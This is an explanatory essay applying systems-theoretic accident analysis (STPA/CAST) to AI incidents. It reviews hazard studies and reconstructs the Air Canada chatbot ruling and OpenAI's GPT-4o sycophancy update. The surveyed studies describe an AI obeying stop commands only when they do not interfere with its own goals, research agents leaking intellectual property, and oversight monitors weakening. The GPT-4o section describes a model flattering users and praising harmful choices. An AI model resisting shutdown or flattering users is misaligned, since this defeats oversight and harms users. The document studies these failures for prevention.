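The earliest of the forward-looking studies is Schulker's 2024 analysis of a question-answering system for military planners. He compared the unsafe control actions he had identified with the measurements then being published for language models. Some measurements were irrelevant to the losses he wanted to prevent, and none helped with cyber and information security, such as the risk that the system would give information to unauthorized people. Security testing has grown a great deal since January 2024, but the comparison is still worth making after an incident. For each unsafe control action, an investigator can ask which test would have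 revealed it and whether anyone ran that test.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius studied an agent that an AI company uses for its own research. He took the scenario from another team's sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. He concentrated on one of six possible losses, the unauthorized loss of the company's intellectual property, and traced four unsafe control actions to their causes. Some causes were organizational. For example, staff might detect a leak but delay shutting down the agent because the company wants the research finished and the security team lacks the authority to insist.

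Mylius found several causes that the sketch had not made explicit. This is weak evidence that STPA is better than other methods, because the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive and, as he accepts, another systematic method might have found the same causes. To indicate the effort involved, he cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. If Google had known in advance about the defects they found, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

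Mylius also suggests that a company could reuse its STPA diagram to begin a CAST quickly after an accident. This would probably save time, but the diagram would need checking because it shows the controls as the designers intended them, while a CAST has to establish which of them were working at the time of the accident. The diagram may also leave out relevant controllers. Mylius left out everything that happens before deployment, so an investigator who suspected a problem with the training or testing would have to add those controllers.

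Barrett and colleagues took a simple control loop, in which people control a process that contains an AI, and made a table of ways each part could contribute to a loss of control. In one entry, regulators have not set a necessary limit because the technology developed faster than the rules. In another, the AI has goals that its designers did not intend and obeys a stop command only when the command does not interfere with those goals. System designers can read the table from effects to causes, and policymakers can read it in the opposite direction.

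An investigator could also use the table's entries as prompts when asking why a controller acted as it did, but ordinary records are not enough to answer some of them. A log may show that an agent kept running after a stop command, but the cause could be unintended goals or a message that arrived late. The table also leaves out interactions between several AI agents, people who attack the system, and management and regulators as controllers. Barrett and colleagues demonstrated the table on an invented case, an intelligence agency that monitors chats with AI agents. They did not compare it with tables based on other methods, and they say that no method can guarantee finding every hazard.

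### Controls with no named controller

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) tried three methods on one case, a coding agent that an AI company uses on its own software. The company is a composite based on laws, research and developers' published safety documents.

One method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), checks a written plan for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback. The published documents describe technical limits and monitoring in some detail but are much vaguer about who is in charge. Four control actions have no named controller:

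- maintaining the policy on access
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarizing them every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI's work
- reporting incidents

The documents also name someone who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can reduce it.

Carlucci and colleagues leave open whether anyone does these jobs, because a company may have assigned them without saying so. But they argue that outsiders should be able to verify the risk assessments and quarterly summaries, since these correspond to legal obligations in California. A CAST analyst working from public documents will have the same difficulty telling an unassigned job from an undisclosed one.

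Their STPA drew attention to delays. An oversight team may correctly decide to stop an agent but act too late because approval is slow or the warning was stuck in a queue.

Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variation in people's work could lead to an accident even if every control works as designed. Their analysis suggested that safeguards could weaken together. Staff grant more exceptions to the rules, reviewers have more code to check, and monitoring rules that never seem to catch anything get removed, each for a sensible reason. A model upgrade could cause a more sudden problem if the monitoring is still calibrated to the old model. The agent's explanation of its code may also sway reviewers, who read it before or alongside the code. These are hypotheses, since FRAM is designed for observing how people actually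 work and the researchers had only documents.

They had worried that public information would be too thin for any of the methods, but it was less of a problem than they expected. This is encouraging for outsiders, but a CAST requires the real control structure, not just a plausible one as in an STPA. To fill the gaps in public information, they recommend that companies publish summary figures, such as the time between an alert and an intervention, and give the full operational data to an auditor in confidence. The same data would help an accident investigator.

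### Incident research without CAST

Some researchers study incidents involving language models without doing a CAST. To address the shortage of evidence, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) links each possible cause of an agent incident to the information needed to test it, and recommends what records developers and deployers should keep for investigators. A CAST would need many of the same records. The paper also notes that a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for root cause analysis but did not explain how to conduct one.

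*AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified records for systems of several autonomous agents. It describes STAMP and CAST as the incumbent methodology for accident analysis, and its records are meant to serve both a blame-free CAST and insurers' and regulators' decisions about responsibility. Combining these purposes may work for automatic logs but is riskier for interviews, because employees who expect their answers to determine who pays may be less candid about what they believed.

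In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three incident databases, with one media article per entry, and used a language model to classify how companies and others reportedly responded. They use STAMP to explain that corporate denial matters because it can delay the feedback that regulators, courts and the public need. The classification does not record whether companies carried out the fixes they announced or whether those fixes worked. The improvement plan in a CAST analysis would have to monitor both.

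### Mistaking a diagram for proof of safety

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues argue that a good score for one component, such as a high AUC ("area under the curve", a common measure of a model's performance), does not make the whole system safe. They recommend STAMP as a way to study the rest of the system, but they also raise a similar problem with STAMP, which is the most serious objection to all this work. They argue that a control structure always leaves out part of the real system, and that the more detailed it is, the more likely people are to assume that a system that passes the analysis is safe.

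Kroll and colleagues warn that safety documents can turn into rituals that have no effect on risk. For example, the furniture shop with the wrong-crib problem could add a daily count of missing recall notices and draw an arrow from the count to an employee. The arrow would look the same whether she acts on the count or deletes it unread. Kroll and colleagues also leave open whether STAMP needs changes for AI systems, whose behavior comes from examples rather than written procedures.

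A related objection, associated with the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that extra controls make a system more complex and may therefore create new accidents. Kroll and colleagues side with Leveson, who replies that an added control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model. A redesign that removes the hazard is better still, because it reduces both risk and complexity.

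This addresses the worry about complexity but not the one about false confidence. The best reply to the second worry is to treat the diagram as a set of claims that could be wrong. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts might draw a different control structure from the same sources, and they call their results "one defensible application of each method". The methods provide a record of each judgment so that someone else can challenge it. An analyst can also note the evidence for every arrow, including whether anyone has seen the feedback arrive or only read that it should.

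A CAST is less exposed to this objection than an STPA because it starts from a loss, and nobody is likely to take its diagram as proof that the system was safe. The danger is that a company will carry out every recommendation and then announce that it has fixed the problem. A year without incidents would only weakly support that claim. As Kroll and colleagues point out, the absence of problems does not prove that a system is safe, even though a problem that occurs proves that it is unsafe. The company should say in advance what evidence would show that the fix had failed. In the hospital's case, that evidence could be a new analysis in which Black patients were again sicker than white patients with the same score.

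## Air Canada's chatbot, from a tribunal ruling

In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger C$812.02 because the chatbot on its website had misdescribed its bereavement fares. The main record is the tribunal's nine-page ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The analysis below is a reconstruction from the ruling and a few other documents, not a published CAST analysis. It covers the first steps of the method, as far as the evidence allows.

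### The refund that did not exist

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people whose close relative has died or is dying. The chatbot answered that customers who had to leave immediately, or had "already travelled", could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page where the airline excluded requests made after the travel was complete.

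Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and a representative said the reduced fare was about $380 each way. The tribunal saw no evidence that the representative mentioned whether customers could claim it afterwards. Moffatt bought a full-fare ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38. On November 17, the day before the flight home, Moffatt applied for the discount.

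In February 2023, Moffatt emailed the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund but offered a $200 coupon.

The tribunal found that Air Canada had negligently misrepresented its procedure and awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (The tribunal made two $10 slips in its arithmetic, one in the total that Moffatt paid and one in the reduced price of the first flight. By its own figures, the damages should have been $670.88.)

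### Loss, hazard and constraint

The loss is that a customer spent money relying on false information. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not otherwise have flown at the last minute at full price. Air Canada also suffered a loss because the decision made international news. *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, notes this coverage in advising companies to settle such cases.

The hazard is that customers act on policy statements that contradict the airline's binding policy. This wording leaves out the chatbot because a telephone representative or an old web page could also mislead customers. The first safety constraint is that everything the airline tells customers about a policy must agree with the binding version. The second is that if a wrong statement does go out, the airline must find and correct it before customers lose money.

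It is less clear which version was binding. The tribunal compared the chatbot's answer with the web page. Air Canada also relied on its tariff, which contains its contract terms, but never submitted the relevant part. An investigator would have to check the page against the tariff before treating the page as correct.

Under the second constraint, two of the dates matter more than they did to the tribunal. When Moffatt applied on November 17, the flight home was still a day away. Someone who read the application at once might have been able to apply the discount to the second ticket, depending on how the airline treated two one-way tickets. The phone call was an earlier opportunity. Air Canada now tells customers on its *Bereavement travel* page to request the fare by phone. If it had the same rule in 2022, Moffatt was already using the right channel when asking about the size of the discount,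 but did not learn that the call was also the time to claim it.

### Who had to keep the answer right

To enforce the first constraint, someone must know every place where the airline describes the policy and have the authority to change each description. The tribunal did not identify anyone with that job. It could have belonged to the staff who set the policy, the staff who ran the chatbot, or an outside supplier, if there was one. Each group could also have assumed that another was doing it.

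Air Canada's defense did not fill this gap. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot", but did not explain why. The tribunal replied that Air Canada was "in effect" calling the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. That description is the tribunal's paraphrase, although commentators such as the technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) present it as the airline's own argument.

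If the argument is read as a description of the control structure, no controller can enforce the constraint. A chatbot could keep its own answers accurate only if it could access the current policy, compare its answers with it and correct any that differed. Nothing in the ruling suggests that this chatbot could do so. If Air Canada's staff had also thought the chatbot was responsible for its own answers, they could have changed the policy and the web page without updating the chatbot's answer.

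It is unclear whether they did think so. The argument came from an employee handling a small claim, who also filed a boilerplate denial of everything Moffatt alleged. The employee may have made the argument only in the hope of winning. Job descriptions, any contract with a supplier and the emails about the last policy change would be much better evidence of who was responsible in 2022.

When a business buys its chatbot from another company, the gap can lie between the two companies. In National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, the lawyer Kirsten Thompson compares this to an employer suing a staffing agency over a bad temp. The employer blames the agency's choice of person, and the agency blames the employer's training. Regulators can settle which company answers to the customer. Under guidance from New Zealand's Commerce Commission in November 2026, a business can be liable if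 its chatbot promises a refund policy the business does not offer, even if it bought the chatbot from someone else, according to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026). The business still has to decide which employee compares the chatbot's answers with the policy.

Such an employee would need feedback, and the easiest way to get it is to test the chatbot. Whenever the policy or the chatbot changes, the employee asks the chatbot about bereavement fares and compares the answer with the policy. The refund desk is another source of feedback. Each application refused because the customer has already travelled is a sign that the customer misunderstood the policy, and a clerk could ask where the misunderstanding came from. Moffatt's complaint did reach the airline, but only after he had paid for his flights.

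It is also unclear what the complaint changed. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) says Air Canada corrected the issue internally, but the ruling records only that the airline had noted the issue. Popchanovska and colleagues classified press reports of companies' responses to AI incidents. They list a longer-term change after an error by Google's Bard chatbot, but none for Air Canada.

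The only safeguard Air Canada pointed to was the link, which would have worked only if Moffatt had opened the page and noticed the contradiction. The chatbot's answer, complete with a form and a deadline, gave him no reason to look further. In Dekker's terms, the correct rule was available but not observable. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which scores the case for insurers, rightly points out that a correct policy source existed but nothing tied the chatbot's output to it. One remedy would be for the chatbot to display the page's own text, so the airline has one fewer copy to keep up to date.

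### Liability is a different question

To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that the reliance caused damage. The tribunal found all five, none of which requires explaining how the wrong answer came about.

In its finding on negligence, the tribunal held that Air Canada did not take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. It explained this mainly by rejecting the idea that customers should double-check one part of a website against another, and did not describe what checks the airline made or what a reasonable check would have been. The tribunal also held that it "makes no difference" whether information comes from a static page or a chatbot. That is sensible for liability, because the customer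 is misled either way, but the difference matters a great deal for prevention. An editor can permanently fix a sentence on a page, while software that composes each answer afresh may get it wrong again.

Courts and accident investigators also treat missing evidence differently. Air Canada offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal assumed that any such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380. This is a fair way to settle a dispute when one side holds the documents. A CAST analyst, however, cannot conclude from Air Canada's silence about its chatbot that nobody maintained it, and has to write "unknown".

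The tribunal ordered only a payment, so Air Canada could comply in full without changing the chatbot or making anyone responsible for it.

### Where the wrong answer may have come from

The tribunal noted that Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot. Many later accounts assume it used a language model. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), for example, uses the case to illustrate AI systems that fill gaps in their knowledge with invented policies. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) says that technical details are unavailable but treats the chatbot as a retrieval-augmented system, in which a language model writes an answer from documents that a search has found. It bases this on the chatbot returning both an answer and a supporting link, but a chatbot without a language model can also return a prewritten answer that includes a link.

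On the available evidence, this may well not be a language-model incident. An Air Canada spokesperson told National Magazine that the chatbot was "developed before generative AI capabilities" became available. McMillan suggests that it may have matched keywords to prewritten answers, one of which was wrong or out of date. An article reproduced on downes.ca reports that the airline had invested heavily in AI for customer service, but that term also covers software that only chooses which prewritten answer to show. The spokesperson's remark is not a technical record, so the question remains open.

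Earlier accounts of Air Canada's bereavement policy make the outdated script more plausible, because the chatbot may have repeated a rule that was once in force. *What are AC's rules on Bereavement Fares?* (Yiu, 2002), posted by an Air Canada representative, gives rules that allowed refunds after travel if the customer applied within 90 days of the bereavement. An undated CTV News guide describes similar refunds, but only for international flights. In *Bereavement Fare* (JB0591, June 2017), a customer thanked the airline for applying the discount after a trip.

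The older rules don't match the chatbot's answer exactly, because they counted the 90 days from the death and the chatbot counted them from the ticket's issue date. Another possible source is Air Canada's separate *Refund Policy in Case of Death*, which also has a 90-day limit, counted from the return date on the ticket. A person writing the chatbot's answers or a program searching for relevant text could have confused the two policies. Nobody has published a test of either explanation.

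The remedy, and whether testing would have caught the problem, depend on how the chatbot produced the answer. If the answer was scripted, everyone who triggered it received the same false promise, and a single test question would have exposed it. In that case, the airline needed a rule requiring a review of the chatbot whenever a policy changed. If a program retrieved the wrong document, the airline needed to remove or relabel that document. If a language model composed the answer, other customers may have received correct ones, and a single test could easily have missed the problem.

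An investigator with access to Air Canada would have at least these questions:

| Part of the control structure | Known from the ruling | Still to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | It gave the wrong rule and linked to the airline's policy page | Was the answer prewritten, retrieved or generated? How many other customers received it? |
| Staff running the chatbot | Nothing | Who wrote or approved its answers? How did they expect to hear of a policy change? |
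| Staff setting the policy | The web page excluded claims after travel | When did the rule last change, and whom did they tell? Did the page match the tariff? |
| Telephone representative | Quoted about $380 per flight | Did the representative know that Moffatt meant to claim later? What did the call instructions cover? |
| Refund staff | Admitted the error in February 2023 and noted it | When did they first learn what the chatbot had told Moffatt? Had others made the same claim? Who received the note? |
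| Management | Nothing | Who was accountable for the chatbot's accuracy, and how much staff time did they allow for checking it? |
| Supplier, if any | Nothing | Who had to update the answers under the contract? |

### Later rulings with more technical detail

Later courts have dealt with systems that did generate their text. In December 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China decided a case about a general-purpose chatbot running on its developer's own language model. According to Sixth Tone, when a user asked about university admissions, the chatbot invented a campus and kept insisting that it existed. It also promised compensation if it was wrong and suggested that the user sue. The user sued for 9,999 yuan and lost.

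According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the court found that the promise did not bind the developer and that the developer had taken reasonable care. It had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface, and it gave evidence of several layers of safeguards on the model's output. The court considered it technically infeasible to review every answer from a chatbot that people can ask about anything. Air Canada had an easier task, because its chatbot was describing the airline's own rules.

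These facts show that the developer took precautions, but the published summaries do not explain why the model invented the campus or why every safeguard failed to stop the claim. A CAST would have to start with those two questions. The ruling also shows that a company can reduce its liability without reducing the hazard, because a warning counts as care in court but does not remove the false statement. The lawyer Ivy Liang advises AI providers to keep incident logs and dated versions of their warnings in case they have to defend themselves, and a CAST would need the same records.

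In June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. The summaries had linked two publishers to scams. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that none of the sources cited in the summaries contained this connection, and that the court rejected Google's argument that users could check those sources themselves. For an investigator, the comparison with the sources is the most informative fact in any of these cases, because it makes an outdated source an unlikely explanation and directs attention to the step in which the software combined what it had found. In Air Canada's case, an investigator would compare the chatbot's answer with every script, page and policy document it could have drawn on in November 2022.

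## The GPT-4o sycophancy update, from OpenAI's postmortem

In 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made the chatbot excessively flattering. Unlike Air Canada, which never explained why its chatbot gave a wrong answer, OpenAI published a postmortem on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In this postmortem, the main record of the failure, the company describes how it trains and tests updates and admits that it launched this one despite doubts among its own expert testers. A second source is the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), for which Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. The CAST below is a reconstruction from these and a few other documents, not a published analysis. Its main question is why launching the update looked reasonable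 to the people who approved it.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The hazard is what *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) calls inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. Agreement alone is not a hazard, since users are often right.

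The loss is the harm people suffer when they act on such an answer. OpenAI acknowledged that the update validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), one user told ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and it responded with praise. It is not publicly known whether this update harmed anyone, though families later sued OpenAI over long conversations with GPT-4o.

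Two safety constraints follow. An update must not make inappropriate agreement more likely, and if one does, OpenAI must notice and reverse it before users act on the answers.

### Five days in April

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | OpenAI's leaders receive puzzling emails from users who feel that ChatGPT understands them as no person ever has. Late in the month, OpenAI releases the version of GPT-4o that staff call GG. |
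| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins to roll out the next version, which staff call HH. |
| Friday, April 25 | The rollout is complete. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announces that it "improved both intelligence and personality". |
| April 26 and 27 | OpenAI monitors early use while users complain about the flattery. Late on Sunday night, staff change the system prompt. |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts to restore GG, which takes about 24 hours. |
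| Tuesday, April 29 | OpenAI publishes a short first statement. |

OpenAI first changed the system prompt, its fastest control. But the company later acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that a prompt affects a model's answers less than further training does. Replacing the model was the stronger remedy, and it took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a great many conversations had taken place before the correction, even though it came within five days.

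The system prompt may also have contributed. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects", as Georgetown Law notes. In the postmortem, OpenAI mentions the prompt only as a remedy. The company could settle whether the prompt contributed by sending the same messages to the old and new models, each with the old and new prompts, and comparing how often each of the four combinations produces flattery.

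The rollback did not remove the hazard either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI's description of GG as "more balanced" is therefore fair only in comparison with HH. HH's testers were comparing it with a model that already flattered people, which may have made the change seem smaller than it was.

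### How rewards shape a model

A developer first trains a model on a huge amount of text and then on examples of good answers. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, compliance with its Model Spec, and whether users like the answer. The developer decides how much each signal counts.

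The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on what it has stored about a user. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company did not describe this signal or publish the weight given to each signal.

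Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a mathematical account of how this can happen. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their idealized version of training, the probability of each answer changes like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the training. An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose that a model flatters in 20% of its answers before this training and that β is 2. The primary signal scores a candid answer one point higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. Training on the primary signal alone reduces flattery to 3%. If the thumbs signal gets a fifth of the weight, flattery falls only to 10%. If a second new signal with the same bias takes another fifth, flattery rises to 27%. Staff who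 tested each new signal separately would have seen flattery fall from its original level, even though adding both signals makes it rise.

Shapira and colleagues also show that strong training can favor flattery even when candid answers score higher on average, if a few flattering answers earn extremely high rewards. Training has almost no effect on a question that the model already answers the same way nearly every time. In their experiments, rewards often favored agreement.

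It is less clear how much people like flattery. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, looked for a preference for flattery in three public datasets of human choices between answers. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, the winning answer was more agreeable than the loser in 28% of comparisons, less agreeable in 20%, and equally agreeable in the rest. This 8-point gap grew to 23 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries, the winning answer to such claims was slightly more often the less agreeable one.

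These results fit OpenAI's cautious wording that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". However, they don't come from ChatGPT's own feedback data, and they are based on choices between two answers, while a thumbs-up rates only one. Shapira's analysis explains why even an occasional preference for agreeable responses may matter, since training can turn a modest preference into a large change in behavior.

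Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models with personal information in the conversation. Placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. If memory contributed, tests that left it out would have understated the problem.

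### From training to launch

The staff who combined the training changes had to turn many small improvements into one model. They tested each change separately, merged the useful ones and passed the result on for evaluation. This was sensible because ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, too many to test, and the staff could expect later tests to catch any bad interaction. An investigator would want to know whether anyone tracked how much influence the primary reward signal still had as the staff added new ones.

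Staff next ran offline evaluations, testing the model on fixed sets of prompts to establish whether it was capable and safe. Most results for math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness looked good. Separate safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mainly covered malicious users. A sycophantic answer typically goes to a well-meaning user and sounds kind, so a model could pass all these tests and still flatter people. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the launch process included no test for it. In CAST's terms, OpenAI had set a constraint without arranging the feedback needed to enforce it.

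Such a test was technically possible. Anthropic had built one in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out, and OpenAI had work of its own under way. OpenAI explains that its reviews of general behavior were less formal than its reviews of recognized safety risks. It had also not focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Someone who thought of personality as a matter of taste would not have seen the lack of a sycophancy test as a safety gap.

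Before launch, expert testers talked with the model to find problems that the measurements had missed, a step OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off and was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

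The two accounts may be compatible. The testers could have discussed flattery among themselves and put something vaguer in their reports, or they could have opened the channel after the launch. The messages and their dates would show which. Either way, the testers had useful information but apparently no authority to stop the update. They also had no sycophancy score to cite, so it was natural for them to describe what they noticed as an impression.

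Staff also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their responses with those of other users. To judge how well the model worked in ordinary use, the people reading the results had thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage figures. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily. Inferring from such figures that a product is good is usually reasonable, because people tend to abandon a tool that repeatedly disappoints them. The inference fails when a bad answer is pleasant and the user doesn't discover that it was bad.

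OpenAI says the people who approved the launch had to decide whether to withhold the update, despite good evaluations and A/B results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". The testers' objection was a feeling that nobody had defined. The approvers launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision OpenAI has since called "the wrong call". OpenAI also expected the change to be fairly subtle and did not plan to announce it proactively. Withholding the update would have delayed its improvements, and the approvers knew they could restore the old version if something went wrong.

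Their reasoning had a flaw that was hard to see from inside the process. A vibe check is meant to catch problems that don't show up in the numbers. If testers need supporting numbers before anyone acts on their concerns, they can stop only the problems that the numbers would have revealed anyway. Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, considers this the biggest mistake in the episode. But a rule that testers always win could block many harmless changes, because experienced people may dislike them. To judge the decision fairly, an investigator would need to know how often testers had called earlier updates "off" and how those updates turned out.

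### The same measure used twice

OpenAI had trained HH partly to earn thumbs-ups, and the A/B test then counted thumbs-ups. Anything that pleases users improves both the training reward and the test result, whether or not it helps them, so the test had the same weakness as the reward.

The approvers should have asked how likely a good A/B test result would be if the testers were right and the model had become sycophantic. Since users sometimes reward flattery, a sycophantic model was at least as likely as a candid one to get a good result. The result was therefore no evidence against the testers' concern, and may even have supported it slightly. The offline evaluations showed that HH could solve math problems but provided little evidence about flattery. Of the three sources of evidence, only the testers' judgment was relevant to the hazard, even though it seemed weaker than the other two.

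OpenAI concluded that its offline evaluations were not broad or deep enough and that its A/B tests lacked the right signals. Both points are correct, but OpenAI treats them as separate defects. The more general problem is the relationship between two parts of the control structure, training and the launch decision. Once a developer trains a model to do well on a measure, that measure becomes weaker evidence that the model is ready to launch, so OpenAI could repeat the problem even with better signals.

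In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if people tire of flattery, as the complaints that weekend suggest some do. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, other users kept returning to sycophantic versions for many hours a day, with devastating consequences, so measuring long-term use can also fail to reveal the harm.

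Within two days, public complaints revealed the sycophancy that the A/B test had missed. One user asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". Perhaps people reading a posted conversation recognize flattery more easily than users in an A/B test because the praise is for a stranger's bad plan rather than their own. A reviewer with no stake in the plan would have had the same advantage before launch.

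### What OpenAI's own account leaves out

Willison compares the postmortem to a good report on a service outage. OpenAI had little to gain by admitting that it launched the update despite its testers' doubts, so the admission is believable. But it published the postmortem only four days after starting the rollback, and it calls its explanation of the training an early assessment. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* uses the case as an example of a cause that was not obvious even to the developer, and recommends testing hypotheses about such causes. OpenAI could test its explanation by retraining the model with one change left out at a time, but outsiders lack the feedback data and reward signals to do so.

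The postmortem is weakest on the *why* level of a CAST. OpenAI writes that "we" decided to launch, without saying who objected, who overruled them or who had the final say. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but they do not say who approved it. OpenAI does not mention a deadline, so readers cannot tell whether the approvers had time to investigate the testers' concern. It also does not discuss the goals it had set for its product staff. By April 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. If so, approvers who trusted the A/B test were judging the update by the company's own standard for the product.

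Georgetown Law lists departures of safety staff in 2024 and a Financial Times report that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. Both are suggestive, but neither shows that anyone rushed this update. In a longer version of their article, Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe safety researchers who wanted ChatGPT to suggest breaks during very long sessions but were unsure how hard to push the product team. Some colleagues thought the supporting study was too small, and the idea lapsed for months. That was a different decision, but it is a reason to ask whether the testers of HH also held back.

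The newspaper's account has its own weaknesses. Some employees spoke anonymously and others with the company's approval. All of them knew by then that the launch had gone badly, so those who recall having doubts may remember them as clearer than they were. To reconstruct the decision, an investigator would need the approval record, the testers' original comments, the scores of the rejected versions, the reward weights and the launch schedule. Georgetown Law asked for similar information in July 2025, including who had authorized the release and what threshold the update had to meet.

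### The promised changes

OpenAI promised several changes in its two statements. Most address real weaknesses, but a CAST would make them more specific:

| OpenAI's promise | What the analysis would add |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Use at least one measure that played no part in training |
| Let behavior problems block a launch, even on qualitative evidence | Name who decides, and require written reasons for overruling testers |
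| Improve A/B tests | Have someone other than the user grade a sample of the answers |
| Sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" test | Ask participants to look for bad advice as well as answers they dislike |
| Give more weight to long-term satisfaction | Limit how far all approval signals together can weaken the primary signal |
| Announce even subtle updates, with known limitations | State which behaviors staff tested and which they did not |

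OpenAI began to measure sycophancy for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It scored the model's answers to realistic conversations and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. According to OpenAI, sycophantic answers in early A/B tests were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These tests were much better suited to the hazard than the ones in April because they measured sycophancy in the answers, not just how much users liked them.

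But OpenAI was now both training and testing for low sycophancy. If it used the same grading method for both, training would not have penalized any subtle flattery the method missed, and testing would not have detected it. OpenAI does not say whether the methods differed. Georgetown Law had already reported experts' warnings that models could become better at sycophancy and harder to catch.

At least once, the company also kept its promise to announce subtle changes. When it made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", it said so publicly and added that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. The forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* quotes this notice and complains that "Great question!" had started to appear.

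There is less evidence about the other promises. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing the model in April 2026. This resembles the promised alpha phase, but partners who try a model on their work may never ask it for personal advice. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of GPT-6 Astra, but does not mention sycophancy. Outsiders might not learn of an update that OpenAI had stopped.

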